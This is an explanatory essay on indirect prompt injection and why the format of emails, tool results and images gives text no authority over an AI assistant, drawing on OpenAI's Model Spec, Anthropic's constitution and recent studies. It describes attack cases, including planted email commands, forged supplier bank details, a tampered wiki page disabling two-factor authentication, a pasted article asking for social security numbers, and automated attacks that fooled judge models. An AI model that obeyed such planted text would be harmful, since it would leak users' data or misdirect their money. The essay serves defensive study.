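# Untrusted inputs to AI systems: why the format of data, tool results and images confers no authority

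## How instructions and data reach a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. An AI assistant is an application that a developer builds around such a model. The application passes the developer's instructions and the user's requests to the model, and often connects it to tools, which are programs for jobs like searching the web, opening email or making a payment. Engineers tend to call an assistant an agent if it uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

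Much of what an assistant processes comes from neither the developer nor the user. A web page comes from whoever published it, and an email can come from anyone who has the address. Such content is untrusted data, meaning that someone other than a principal (a party entitled to direct the assistant) could have written or altered it. Most untrusted data is harmless, and much of it is what the user wants processed. The security problem is that a stranger can make text look like something else, such as an order from the developer or a line from a payment system's records. Authority, the standing to give the assistant instructions it should follow, depends on who wrote the text and whether a principal chose to let it direct the assistant, not on how the text looks. Models can still respond to how it looks, partly because of the way input reaches them.

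### One sequence of tokens

Before any text reaches a model, software splits it into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, treats a token as the smallest piece into which a message is split: a whole word, part of a word, or a small part of an image or sound recording. Each token has a number, and the model's input is an ordered list of these numbers. The model uses the whole list to compute which token is likely to come next. The software then adds a token to the end and runs the computation again on the longer list, repeating this some hundreds of times for an answer of several paragraphs.

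A language model receives a chat as a single sequence, though the screen shows separate messages from separate speakers. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers who work with open models, explains that the application keeps a list of messages and a template flattens the list into that sequence. The template usually marks off the messages with control tokens, including role labels that mark each message as system, developer, user, assistant or tool text. These markers are a convention that each model learned in training. The guide gives the example of two chat models that come from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

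OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the documentation for the company's gpt-oss models, includes a complete example of a model's input. It starts with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date. The next message, from the developer, contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and a list of weather functions. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco, and this question is followed by a line of the model's own reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees. The reply is in JSON, a text format that arranges data as named fields between braces and quotation marks. The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Only tokens separate the instruction about tone from the temperature in San Francisco, and a few of them have reserved numbers, such as 200006 for the start of a message.

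The application, not the model, assigns each message its role. A role label therefore shows where the application put the text, which often but not always indicates who wrote it. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and it lets developers submit assistant messages that no assistant generated. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, applications return the output of a developer's tool to Claude models in a message with the user role, though in its own type of block. OpenAI also ranks the roles by authority to resolve conflicts between instructions.

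### The tool loop

A language model can only output tokens, so it cannot open an inbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how an application runs tools for the model. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs the tool, wraps the output as a tool result, and sends a new request that contains the original messages, the model's response and the result. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

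Each pass makes the input longer. Anthropic's interface is stateless, so the application has to send the full history every time, and an email that the assistant opened in its second step is normally still in the input at the ninth. *AgentSys* (2026), a design for managing the memory of agents, treats this persistence as a critical aspect of attacks on them, because the model processes the planted text again at every later decision, which gives the attacker another chance each time.

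Anthropic allows tool results to contain text, images, documents and search results. Retrieved documents enter the model's input this way when a search tool returns them. When a tool returns JSON, the braces that a conventional program would use to find the fields enter the input as tokens, like the rest of the text. Images also become part of the input, and legible words in a screenshot can influence the output much as typed words can.

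Notes from earlier sessions can also arrive as tool results. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model saves what it has learned in files, and the application returns their contents this way in a later conversation. If the model saves a note from a stranger's web page, the note comes back later as one of the assistant's own files. All these routes into the model are channels, and they differ greatly in who can write to them. Yet *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting planted instructions, points out that the application merges their content into a single token sequence, and the same layers of the neural network process all of it.

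### Code and data in conventional software

Conventional programs had a version of this problem, and programmers solved the best-known case, SQL injection. A website that looks up a customer by name sends a command to a database in a language named SQL. If the programmer builds the command by inserting the visitor's text directly into it, a visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database's parser (the component that works out the structure of a command by fixed rules) never treats the text as part of the command, and the database only looks it up as a name.

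David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a fix for language models like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because the fix removes the underlying confusion between data and instructions. He also cites memory tagging in ARM processors, where the hardware enforces a separation. A language model has no equivalent place for such a fix because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and any of that text can shift the prediction.

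Some of that influence is intended, because a summary of an email has to depend on the email. The developer wants the email to affect the content of the summary, but wants the user to choose the task. A model learns to make this distinction from examples, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will. Training helps, as do markers around the data and filters for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that inherently lacks it, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate the problem as fully as programmers have mitigated SQL injection. His forecast is only about the model, though, and he recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do whatever the model outputs.

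### Indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In the early cases the attacker was the user, who typed text meant to override the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is in content that the model retrieves and reads during a task. They named this indirect prompt injection, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits them with the first systematic account of it.

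Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4, along with code-completion engines and some test applications. Those systems are now out of date, but the delivery routes they listed are still relevant. An attacker could put text on a public page and use search-engine tricks to get it retrieved, plant it in a code repository, send it by email or hide it in an image. In Microsoft's Edge browser, text on the open page affected the model in the chat sidebar even when the user could not see that text. Greshake and colleagues also included cases where the attacker persuades a user to copy and paste the hostile text, although these fit the definition of indirect prompt injection poorly because the text arrives in the user's own message. They described attacks that copy themselves into an assistant's memory and persist after the session ends. They compared the whole class of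 attacks to arbitrary code execution, in which an outsider runs programs of their choice on somebody else's machine.

A typical attack involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source the agent consults. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the attack to a mismatch of authority between them. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, and a tool's provider may decide what data it returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task.

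### The invoices in the inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoices in an inbox. The developer has given the assistant tools that fetch email, open attachments and pictures, and make payments. A stranger can send email to that inbox.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, go through a similar email record field by field. They count the names of the fields as trusted, because the mail tool assigns them, and also the message identifier and the sender, because the mail service generates those. The subject and the body are untrusted. Applied to the invoices, with attachments and pictures added, the division looks like this:

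| Part of the input | Who writes it | Can the stranger write it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions | The developer | No |
| The request to pay the invoices | The user | No |
| Field names, message identifier, sender | The mail tool and mail service | No |
| Subject line | Whoever sent the email | Yes |
| Body | Whoever sent the email | Yes |
| Attachment, such as an invoice file | Whoever sent the email | Yes |
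| Picture, such as a scanned bill | Whoever sent the email | Yes |

The entry for the sender is slightly too broad. In everyday email, senders choose the display name that appears beside their address, so only the address belongs in that row, and only if the mail service has verified it.

The case is awkward because the user wants the assistant to act on things that outsiders wrote. Even an honest supplier's bank details and the amount due are in the rows marked "yes", so an assistant that ignored those rows could not pay any bills.

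Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of indirect prompt injection by how the model misinterprets the planted text. In instruction injection, the model treats the text as a command. An assistant asked to pay invoices might instead forward confidential mail to the attacker. In data injection, the model treats the text as trusted data. The assistant still pays invoices, as the user asked, but it works from a false record, such as a second email that appears to come from a known supplier but that the mail service never delivered.

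They also state the difference formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text. The attacker can only place $D_A$ inside the untrusted data, which gives $D_U \| D_A$. Instruction injection succeeds when

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)),$$

that is, when the model's output is almost what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions. Data injection succeeds when

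$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

The left-hand sides are identical. The attacker has the same access in both cases, and only the way the model misinterprets the text differs.

*AgentSys* instead sorts attacks by outcome. One of its categories covers planted text that corrupts the data an agent relies on and so alters the arguments of its tool calls. The same email can fall into different categories under the two schemes. A planted command to change an account number corrupts the data for a payment, but it is still instruction injection as Choi and colleagues define it, because the model followed it as a command.

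The usual measure for either kind of injection is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because a model may not follow a command planted in an email. Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, Choi and colleagues measured success rates of 0.0% to 0.7% for instruction injection and up to 50.0% for data injection. The rates differ because most existing defences try to keep data from acting as instructions, and a forged sender can mislead a model without acting as an instruction.

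Even a 0.7% success rate is a greater risk than it looks when anyone can write to the inbox. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance, a stranger who sent a hundred emails would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that failed once will probably fail again, but the stranger can change the wording.

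## Format and authority

The claim that the look of a text gives it no right to direct an assistant rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Authority belongs to parties. Content has authority only if a principal wrote it or delegated to it. (Delegation is a principal's decision to let some other content direct the assistant, within a stated scope.)
2. Whoever can write to a channel can usually produce any format in it.
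3. So format is evidence of source only where something outside the writer's control guarantees it.
4. So format alone confers no authority.

The argument needs more than its opening step, that a pair of braces is neither an author nor a delegation, because an assistant cannot see who typed a piece of text. It has to infer the author from the available evidence, and an official format looks like good evidence of an official author. The steps about imitation establish when it really is good evidence.

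### Authority belongs to parties

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It names three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt acts as an operator.

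A conversation can include people and programs whose instructions Claude does not have to follow, because they are not its principals. If Claude is translating for one person who is talking to another, the other person cannot give it instructions. If one instance of Claude assigns work to other instances, it is their operator or user, but it treats the reports they send back as information, not instructions.

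Sensible people often act on a stranger's instructions as evidence, without treating the stranger as an authority. A driver who passes a hand-painted board reading "bridge out, turn back" will turn back without asking who painted it, because the board is evidence about the bridge and the driver already wanted to avoid the danger. An assistant can likewise treat a stranger's instruction as a sign of what somebody wants or as a warning worth checking. Deciding how far to believe the warning is separate from deciding whether to obey it.

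Text has the authority of an instruction only if a principal wrote it or delegated authority to its source. But not everything a principal writes is an instruction. For example, a developer may list sample attacks in a system prompt so that the model can recognise them. The developer isn't telling the model to follow the commands in those samples.

Askell and colleagues discuss unverified text in the user's turn that seems to come from the operator. Claude should be wary of giving such text more than user-level trust. But if the text only asks Claude to be more careful, for instance to avoid swearing that the operator has allowed, Claude can comply. The text's official appearance doesn't affect this decision, because a user is also entitled to ask for clean language.

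That reasoning does not extend to strangers. A line in an email that tells the assistant to hold all payments to a supplier is cautious in a way, but the sender has no authority to request this hold, and a competitor of the supplier might have reason to send such an email.

### What a writer can and cannot imitate

Anyone who can send an email can usually imitate a text format, because it consists of characters they can type. The body of a message can contain a letterhead, a reference number, JSON with a payment system's field names, or a line in capitals that looks like a notice from the developer. None of this requires access to the payment system or the developer's account. However, there are some formats that a writer cannot reproduce.

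Role labels are the closest example, since the application sets them. As long as it encodes an email's body as ordinary text, the sender cannot create a real role marker, only words that resemble one. The label is therefore a format with an outside guarantee, though not a guarantee of authorship. A developer who copies a web page into a developer message has put a stranger's words under the developer's label. (How well models distinguish a real label from an imitation is a question for experiments.)

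A digital signature gives a stronger guarantee. The signer uses a secret key to compute a number from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. A stranger can type something that looks like a signature, but it will fail the check. Ordinary software has to run the check, because anyone could have written the words "signature valid" in the text a model reads.

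Even a valid signature proves only who signed. If a supplier signs an email that orders the assistant to pay early, the assistant can be sure the supplier wrote it, but the supplier is still not a principal. The same is true of signed images. An attacker can also resend an old signed order unchanged, and its signature will still be valid. The software can detect the repeat only if the signed text includes a date or serial number that it can compare with earlier orders.

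A schema describes the fields a record must have and the type of value each field may hold, and a validator rejects records that do not fit. Anyone who knows the schema can write a record that fits, so passing validation shows that a record is well formed but does not show who wrote it. Validation can still limit what an untrusted author can write. If the amount field on an invoice accepts only a number, someone who controls only that field can lie about the amount but cannot write a command there. A free-text field for the payment reference can contain a command.

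### Official-looking text that usually is official

The best objection to the argument is that format seems to be good evidence of source, even if it doesn't guarantee it. Most emails that look like a supplier's invoice are a supplier's invoice, so an assistant that judges by appearance will nearly always be right.

Bayes' rule shows where this confidence comes from. Let $G$ mean that a message is genuine, $F$ that somebody forged it, and $L$ that it looks official. Then

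$$\frac{P(G \mid L)}{P(F \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid G)}{P(L \mid F)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(F)}.$$

The format affects only the fraction $P(L \mid G)/P(L \mid F)$. If a forger can easily copy the look, nearly every forgery has it, and this fraction cannot rise much above 1. The confidence comes instead from $P(G)/P(F)$, which is high because most senders are honest. A wrong format is more informative than a right one. Payment systems seldom misspell their own names, so a message that misspells the system's name probably did not come from that system.

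The share of honest senders also varies with what the message asks for. Suppose that one in 1,000 official-looking supplier emails is a forgery, that every forgery asks for payment to a new account, and that one in 500 genuine emails does the same. Out of 1,000 emails, about two genuine emails and one forgery ask for payment to a new account, so a third of those requests are fraudulent. Forgers generally send messages that would benefit them if believed, and an assistant that trusted official-looking text would give them a reason to send more.

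The objection is also limited, because a high probability that text is official helps to establish authority only if the text comes from a principal, and principals normally have their own channels. For example, even if the assistant were certain that an invoice came from the supplier, it would still need the user's instruction to pay it.

### Marks that lower standing

A principal can use format to mark text as information rather than instructions. For example, a developer can put a customer's comment in quotation marks or a JSON field to show that the model should process the comment, not obey it. This works because the developer has the authority to decide how the model treats the comment. A stranger who uses the same formatting has no such authority, and gains none by leaving it out, because plain text in a tool result has no more authority than quoted text in one.

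This asymmetry fits in a single line. Let $w$ be the authority of whoever wrote a piece of text, $f$ the ceiling that its format sets, and $d$ the most that any principal has delegated to it, with zero for no authority. Then

$$\text{authority} \le \max(\min(w, f),\ d).$$

For a stranger, $w = 0$, so $\min(w, f)$ is zero whatever the format. Only $d$ could raise the result, and only a principal can set $d$. When a developer quotes text, $f = 0$, so the minimum is still zero despite the developer's high standing. The formula gives the authority a text should have, but a model has to estimate $w$ from the input, and a misleading format can make that estimate wrong.

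If a comment enclosed in quotation marks contains a closing quotation mark, the rest of the comment may look like the developer's words. JSON and XML avoid this by escaping such characters, or writing them in a different form, while YAML relies on indentation. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in a special container named untrusted_text where one is available, and otherwise in one of these three formats. It warns that without such formatting, the model can find it extremely difficult to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions.

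### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's ranking of the roles belongs to a wider scheme that gives every instruction a level of authority. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 has six levels:

| Level | What has it |
|---|---|
| Root | Sections of the Spec that no message can override |
| System | Spec sections at this level, and system messages, which only OpenAI can supply |
| Developer | Spec sections at this level, and developer messages |
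| User | Spec sections at this level, and user messages |
| Guideline | Spec sections that a developer or user can override even by implication |
| No Authority | Assistant and tool messages, and quoted text, untrusted text, images and sound in any other message |

The model should first collect candidate instructions from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Text with no authority becomes a candidate only if a principal has delegated authority to it. The model's own earlier messages also have no authority by default, so repeating a planted command in its notes does not give the command any authority.

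The section "Ignore untrusted data by default" covers text in quotation marks, YAML, JSON or XML, along with attachments, images and tool outputs. OpenAI wants models to treat any instructions there as information. In one example, a developer asks a model whether a quoted website comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should answer that it is spam. The section is at root level, so developers and users cannot switch the rule off, although they can delegate authority under it.

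OpenAI's procedure does rely on format in one case. It treats unquoted plain text in a user message as the user's instruction, although the user may have pasted it from elsewhere. To address this, OpenAI adds a rule that the model should try to infer where pasted text begins and ends and treat it as if the user had quoted it.

In the first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI already wanted models to treat instructions in quoted text and tool outputs as information. But it ranked the message roles as platform, developer, user and tool, which gave tool messages the lowest authority instead of none. Under that ranking, a model would still follow an instruction in a tool message if it didn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to add a link to the assistant's answer, and this might not conflict with anything the user or developer wrote. If tool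 messages had no authority, the model would need a principal's permission to follow that instruction.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order of authority by then as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. The wording on exceptions also changed. In 2024, explicit unquoted instructions could override the default. By October 2025, OpenAI described this as delegation and accepted that users may delegate implicitly.

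OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The changes include an update to the chain of command, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

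Some of the changes that thezvi lists affect how models handle untrusted input. OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk, whereas it previously treated it as one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. Under a new note, the model may not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. OpenAI had invoked this rule for cases where the origin of an instruction is unclear and the action would be costly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

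### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's rule is nearly the same as OpenAI's, but Askell and colleagues base it on parties instead of listing containers and formats. They put everything that does not come from a principal in one category. It includes "conversational inputs" such as tool results, search results and documents, even documents the user supplied. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, then decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. *Claude's Constitution*, on Anthropic's website, has the same rule.

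A rule about principals covers a new format from the day it appears, whereas a list of formats can have gaps and may not clearly cover a new kind of attachment. However, a rule about principals requires the model to work out who the author is, with less help from visible signs. OpenAI's list gives a model something it can check, which is presumably easier to train and test.

Neither company asks its models to distrust all such content equally. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and be sceptical of a low-quality website. These judgements about reliability do not change the rule on instructions.

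Strangers may also want to impersonate Anthropic. It is the highest-ranking principal, so its style is the most useful to copy, and its name on a message is poor evidence that the message is genuine. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* still lists claims of authority and prompt injection among the constitution's unsettled questions.

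### What a principal delegates

Assistants can't ignore every instruction in untrusted data, because users often ask them to act on text that other people wrote. The assistant then has to work out how much authority the user has given that text, which makes the rules harder to apply.

In an example from OpenAI, a shop's developer puts a customer's communication preferences in quotation marks and asks the model to adapt its style to them, but to ignore anything that would affect the substance of what it does. The preferences ask the model to end each reply with a set phrase of thanks and to give the customer any shipping discount they request. OpenAI counts both offering free shipping and leaving out the thanks as errors. The developer let the preferences control only style, so the model must follow the line about thanks but not the one about discounts.

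A user who types "complete the to-dos in this file" asks the AI to follow instructions in the file but does not clearly state which ones. The request covers items that a reader would recognise as the user's tasks, but not an item that asks for the user's passwords. It also cannot cover anything the developer has forbidden, because the user has no authority to permit it.

Other items, such as deleting old customer records, are harder. OpenAI advises models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

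Delegating to specific text also differs from delegating to the place where it is stored. A user who wrote the list this morning chose its words, but one who points to a shared list in effect gives some authority to whoever edits it next. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a user who asks the assistant to follow the IT department's new security procedures on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user explicitly delegated to this page, but did so to make the accounts safer. Because these steps make them less safe, the assistant should stop and ask for confirmation.

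Many code repositories contain a file named AGENTS.md with instructions for AI agents. OpenAI regards a request to implement a feature as implicit permission to follow such files, along with README files and relevant code comments. This permission is limited to the feature, so it covers rules about naming, layout and tests but not an instruction to send the project's access keys to an outside address.

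OpenAI adds that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a file named stuff.txt in a downloads folder. This is a reasonable guess about what the user knows and controls, but a file name is also a format, and anyone can name a file AGENTS.md. If the user copied the repository from a stranger, the stranger wrote the instructions. If a project accepts changes from outsiders, the file deserves about as much trust as the process for approving those changes.

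When a user pastes an email into a request, the application labels the whole message as the user's, even though someone else wrote most of it. In OpenAI's example, the user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and send the results to an outside address. The model should write the summary, mention the instruction, and ask whether the user meant it.

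A strict rule against following instructions in pasted text would also fail, because people sometimes paste text they want the assistant to carry out, such as a colleague's brief for a report. The user's words around the pasted text usually make clear what they want. Someone who pastes a supplier's reminder and adds "please sort this out" presumably wants the assistant to pay that bill, but has not let the supplier decide which other bills to pay. If the surrounding words don't make the request clear, the assistant should decide whether to ask based on how much harm a mistake would do.

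Suppose a user forwards a message in which their manager wants the quarterly figures sent to an auditor by Friday. The manager's authority over the user comes from an employment contract to which the assistant is not a party. If the user forwards the message without comment, the assistant knows what the manager wants from the user and can offer to help. If the user adds "please do what she asks", the user has authorized the assistant to send those figures to that auditor. This does not give the assistant the manager's access rights, so if the manager can open the payroll files and the user cannot, the assistant still cannot open them on the user's behalf.

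An employer that pays for the assistant may want its managers, who represent it, to assign the assistant work. It can arrange this as the operator, for example by stating in the system prompt that managers may assign work through a certain channel. Until it does, a manager's name at the top of a forwarded message is only text that anyone who handled the message could have edited. The user probably agreed to the order because they believed the manager wrote it, and if somebody else did, the user's consent is based on a mistake. This may not matter much if the order concerns figures that will soon be public, but for a large payment the assistant should check with the user, who can ask the manager directly.

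Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which a user gives the model standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop in one case involving the bank details. The user has delegated routine payments to a known supplier, so an invoice can set an amount within the limit, but being under the limit does not authorize payment to a new recipient.

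OpenAI recommends recording such limits in structured fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that software can enforce them. Every scope should also have an end time, when the assistant stops until somebody confirms a new scope. If the assistant passes work to other agents, the same limits should apply to them.

### The confused deputy

OpenAI compares these limits to the principle of least privilege and to capability-based security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, describes least privilege: every program and user should have only the rights the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or attack. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a payment tool, and without one it cannot pay a forger even if a message deceives it.

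Two other principles in the survey resemble the argument about format. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. "No Authority" applies the same default to instructions. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access for authority, which Saltzer and Schroeder noted requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Conventional operating systems can come close because they record which user started each program. A language model has no comparable record of where each sentence in its input came from.

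In a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy described what goes wrong when a program acts for more than one party. A company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one customer chose the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

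The compiler was the deputy. It held rights from the company and took requests from customers, and when it opened the file, nothing showed whose rights it was using. An assistant that pays invoices similarly holds the user's right to make payments and reads account numbers that strangers supply. A stranger doesn't have to break into the bank if the assistant will use the user's right for the stranger's purpose. Hardy's customer supplied a file name, which was exactly what the compiler expected, so there was no need to disguise a command. The harm came from combining a valid name with the company's right, and data injection works in much the same way.

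Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The customer would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability to pass, and the compiler would not use its own rights on the customer's behalf. For the invoices, the user could give the assistant a capability to pay each of ten known suppliers instead of a general right to send money. The payment tool would then not accept a stranger's account number.

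Capabilities suit an assistant less well than they suit Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own settings, so a programmer could attach a different right to each. A language model receives everything in one sequence and may produce an account number without any record of which email it came from. Capabilities also cannot prevent misuse within the rights the user has granted, so a forged reminder could still lead the assistant to pay a real supplier twice.

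## Authority to command and credibility about facts

An assistant has to judge separately whether a source has the authority to direct it and how credible the source is on a given matter of fact. The word "trust" covers both judgements. A bank is highly credible about the balance of a user's account, but it has no right to decide what the user's assistant does with the money.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described this difference as one between practical and theoretical authority. A practical authority gives people reasons to act. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator's decision replaces their arguments and settles what they must do. A theoretical authority, such as an expert on volcanoes, gives people reasons to believe something but leaves them to decide what to do about it.

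On Raz's account, a person normally has authority over others if they would act better by following that person than by judging for themselves, so superior knowledge can help to establish a right to command. Under the rules for AI assistants, by contrast, developers and users have authority because of their roles, and an expert gains none by knowing far more than they do.

| | Credible on this matter | Not credible on this matter |
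|---|---|---|
| May direct the assistant | A user who states which suppliers they want to pay | A user who misremembers the amount of a bill |
| May not direct the assistant | A thermometer in a cold store | A stranger's email about a supplier's new bank account |

A thermometer has no authority over the assistant, but its reading can still change what the assistant does. If the user has asked for a warning whenever the store gets above 5 degrees, a reading of 8 should lead to a warning because of that request. The user has the authority to give instructions but can still be wrong about the facts. If they ask the assistant to pay the £400 they owe a supplier and the bill is for £4,000, the assistant should point out the difference and let them decide how much to pay.

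Instruction injection gets an AI system to obey text that has no authority, while data injection gets it to believe information that is not credible. A rule against obeying tool results therefore does not protect the system from a false account number in one.

### Untrusted text in mock tool results

OpenAI gives tool messages no authority, so a developer might expect a tool result to be the safest place to put untrusted text. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this idea and expected it to work. They studied models that judge other models' answers. To separate the answer from the judge's instructions, they used a mock tool call, in which the developer writes a history where the judge appears to have called a tool and received the answer, though no tool runs.

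The judge had three tasks. In the grading task, it received a school mathematics problem, the correct answer and a candidate's response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. An attack succeeded if the judge marked a text containing no solution as correct. In the scoring task, the judge scored a response from 1 to 10, and the attacker needed at least 5. In the comparison task, the attacker's text had to beat a genuine answer from OpenAI's o3-mini model.

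Seven models did each task under five layouts. The simplest put everything in one user message. Another moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and a third also moved the candidate's response to a mock tool result. The other two added a warning that the response was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. One of these kept the response in the user message, and the other put it in the mock tool result.

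Hand-written attacks might have suited one layout better than another, so Gros and Gleave automated the search for them. For every combination of task, model and layout they ran 18 searches, six with each of three attacking models. The attacking model proposed a text, saw how often it fooled the judge on 20 problems, read some of the judge's replies and tried again, for seven rounds. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new problems. These are the average attack success rates in the grading task, in per cent:

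| Model | One user message | System and user messages | Mock tool result | System and user messages, with warning | Mock tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
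| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

Without a warning, the mock tool result had the highest average for all seven models. The judges still graded ordinary answers almost perfectly, so the layout had not simply confused them. Gros and Gleave made three comparisons per model between layouts with and without the mock tool, and the mock tool clearly made attacks more successful in 17 of the 21.

A real attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so Gros and Gleave also reported the upper quartile, the success rate that the best quarter of the searches reached or exceeded. For GPT-5.4 this was 0.90 with separate system and user messages and no warning, 0.00 with only a warning in the system message, 0.97 with the mock tool, and 0.86 with the mock tool and a warning. So for the strongest attacks on this model, the mock tool did harm mainly by cancelling most of the warning's benefit. The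 warning did not protect every model, since the upper quartile for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.80 with the warning and no mock tool.

Across the three tasks, the mock tool clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly lowered it in one. Chance alone would produce one or two clear results in each direction. The scoring task showed little difference for most models at first, but the software took the first number in the judge's reply as the score, so a judge that quoted the attacker's 10 and then gave 1 point counted as fooled. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches using the last number, attack success was higher with the mock tool in 11 of 18 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was 21% with the mock tool and 1% to 2% without it. In the comparison task, most attacks failed under every layout, perhaps because the attacker did not know whether its text would come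 first or second.

Only the Qwen judges reported any extended reasoning before they answered. When Gros and Gleave reran the grading attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium level of reasoning, the success rate with the mock tool fell from 97% to 27%, close to the 25% without the tool. Adding the warning lowered the rate to 8%. This is encouraging, but the attacking models had developed those texts against GPT-5.4-mini without the extra reasoning, and a new search might find more effective ones.

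Gros and Gleave acknowledge the study's limits. It covered only three tasks, and seven rounds of search will not find the strongest attacks. One text also had to work on every question, whereas a real attacker could fit the text to the question. The mock tool was simple, and a model might treat a file it opened during real work differently. The results support only the conclusion that developers cannot assume a model will be warier of text because it arrives in the role with the least authority.

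### Do models treat tools as sources of truth?

Gros and Gleave's tentative explanation is that training may teach models to rely on tool results, because these are usually correct in the examples that models learn from. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already passed a check, which a model might find more believable in a tool result. Other attacks were fake orders from someone in charge, so the experiment cannot show whether the mock tool made judges more likely to believe a text or more likely to obey it.

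Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested belief separately from obedience by using false tool results that contained no commands. They gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code to do arithmetic. They then altered only the part of each result that mattered for the answer. When the alteration was plausible, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for arithmetic.

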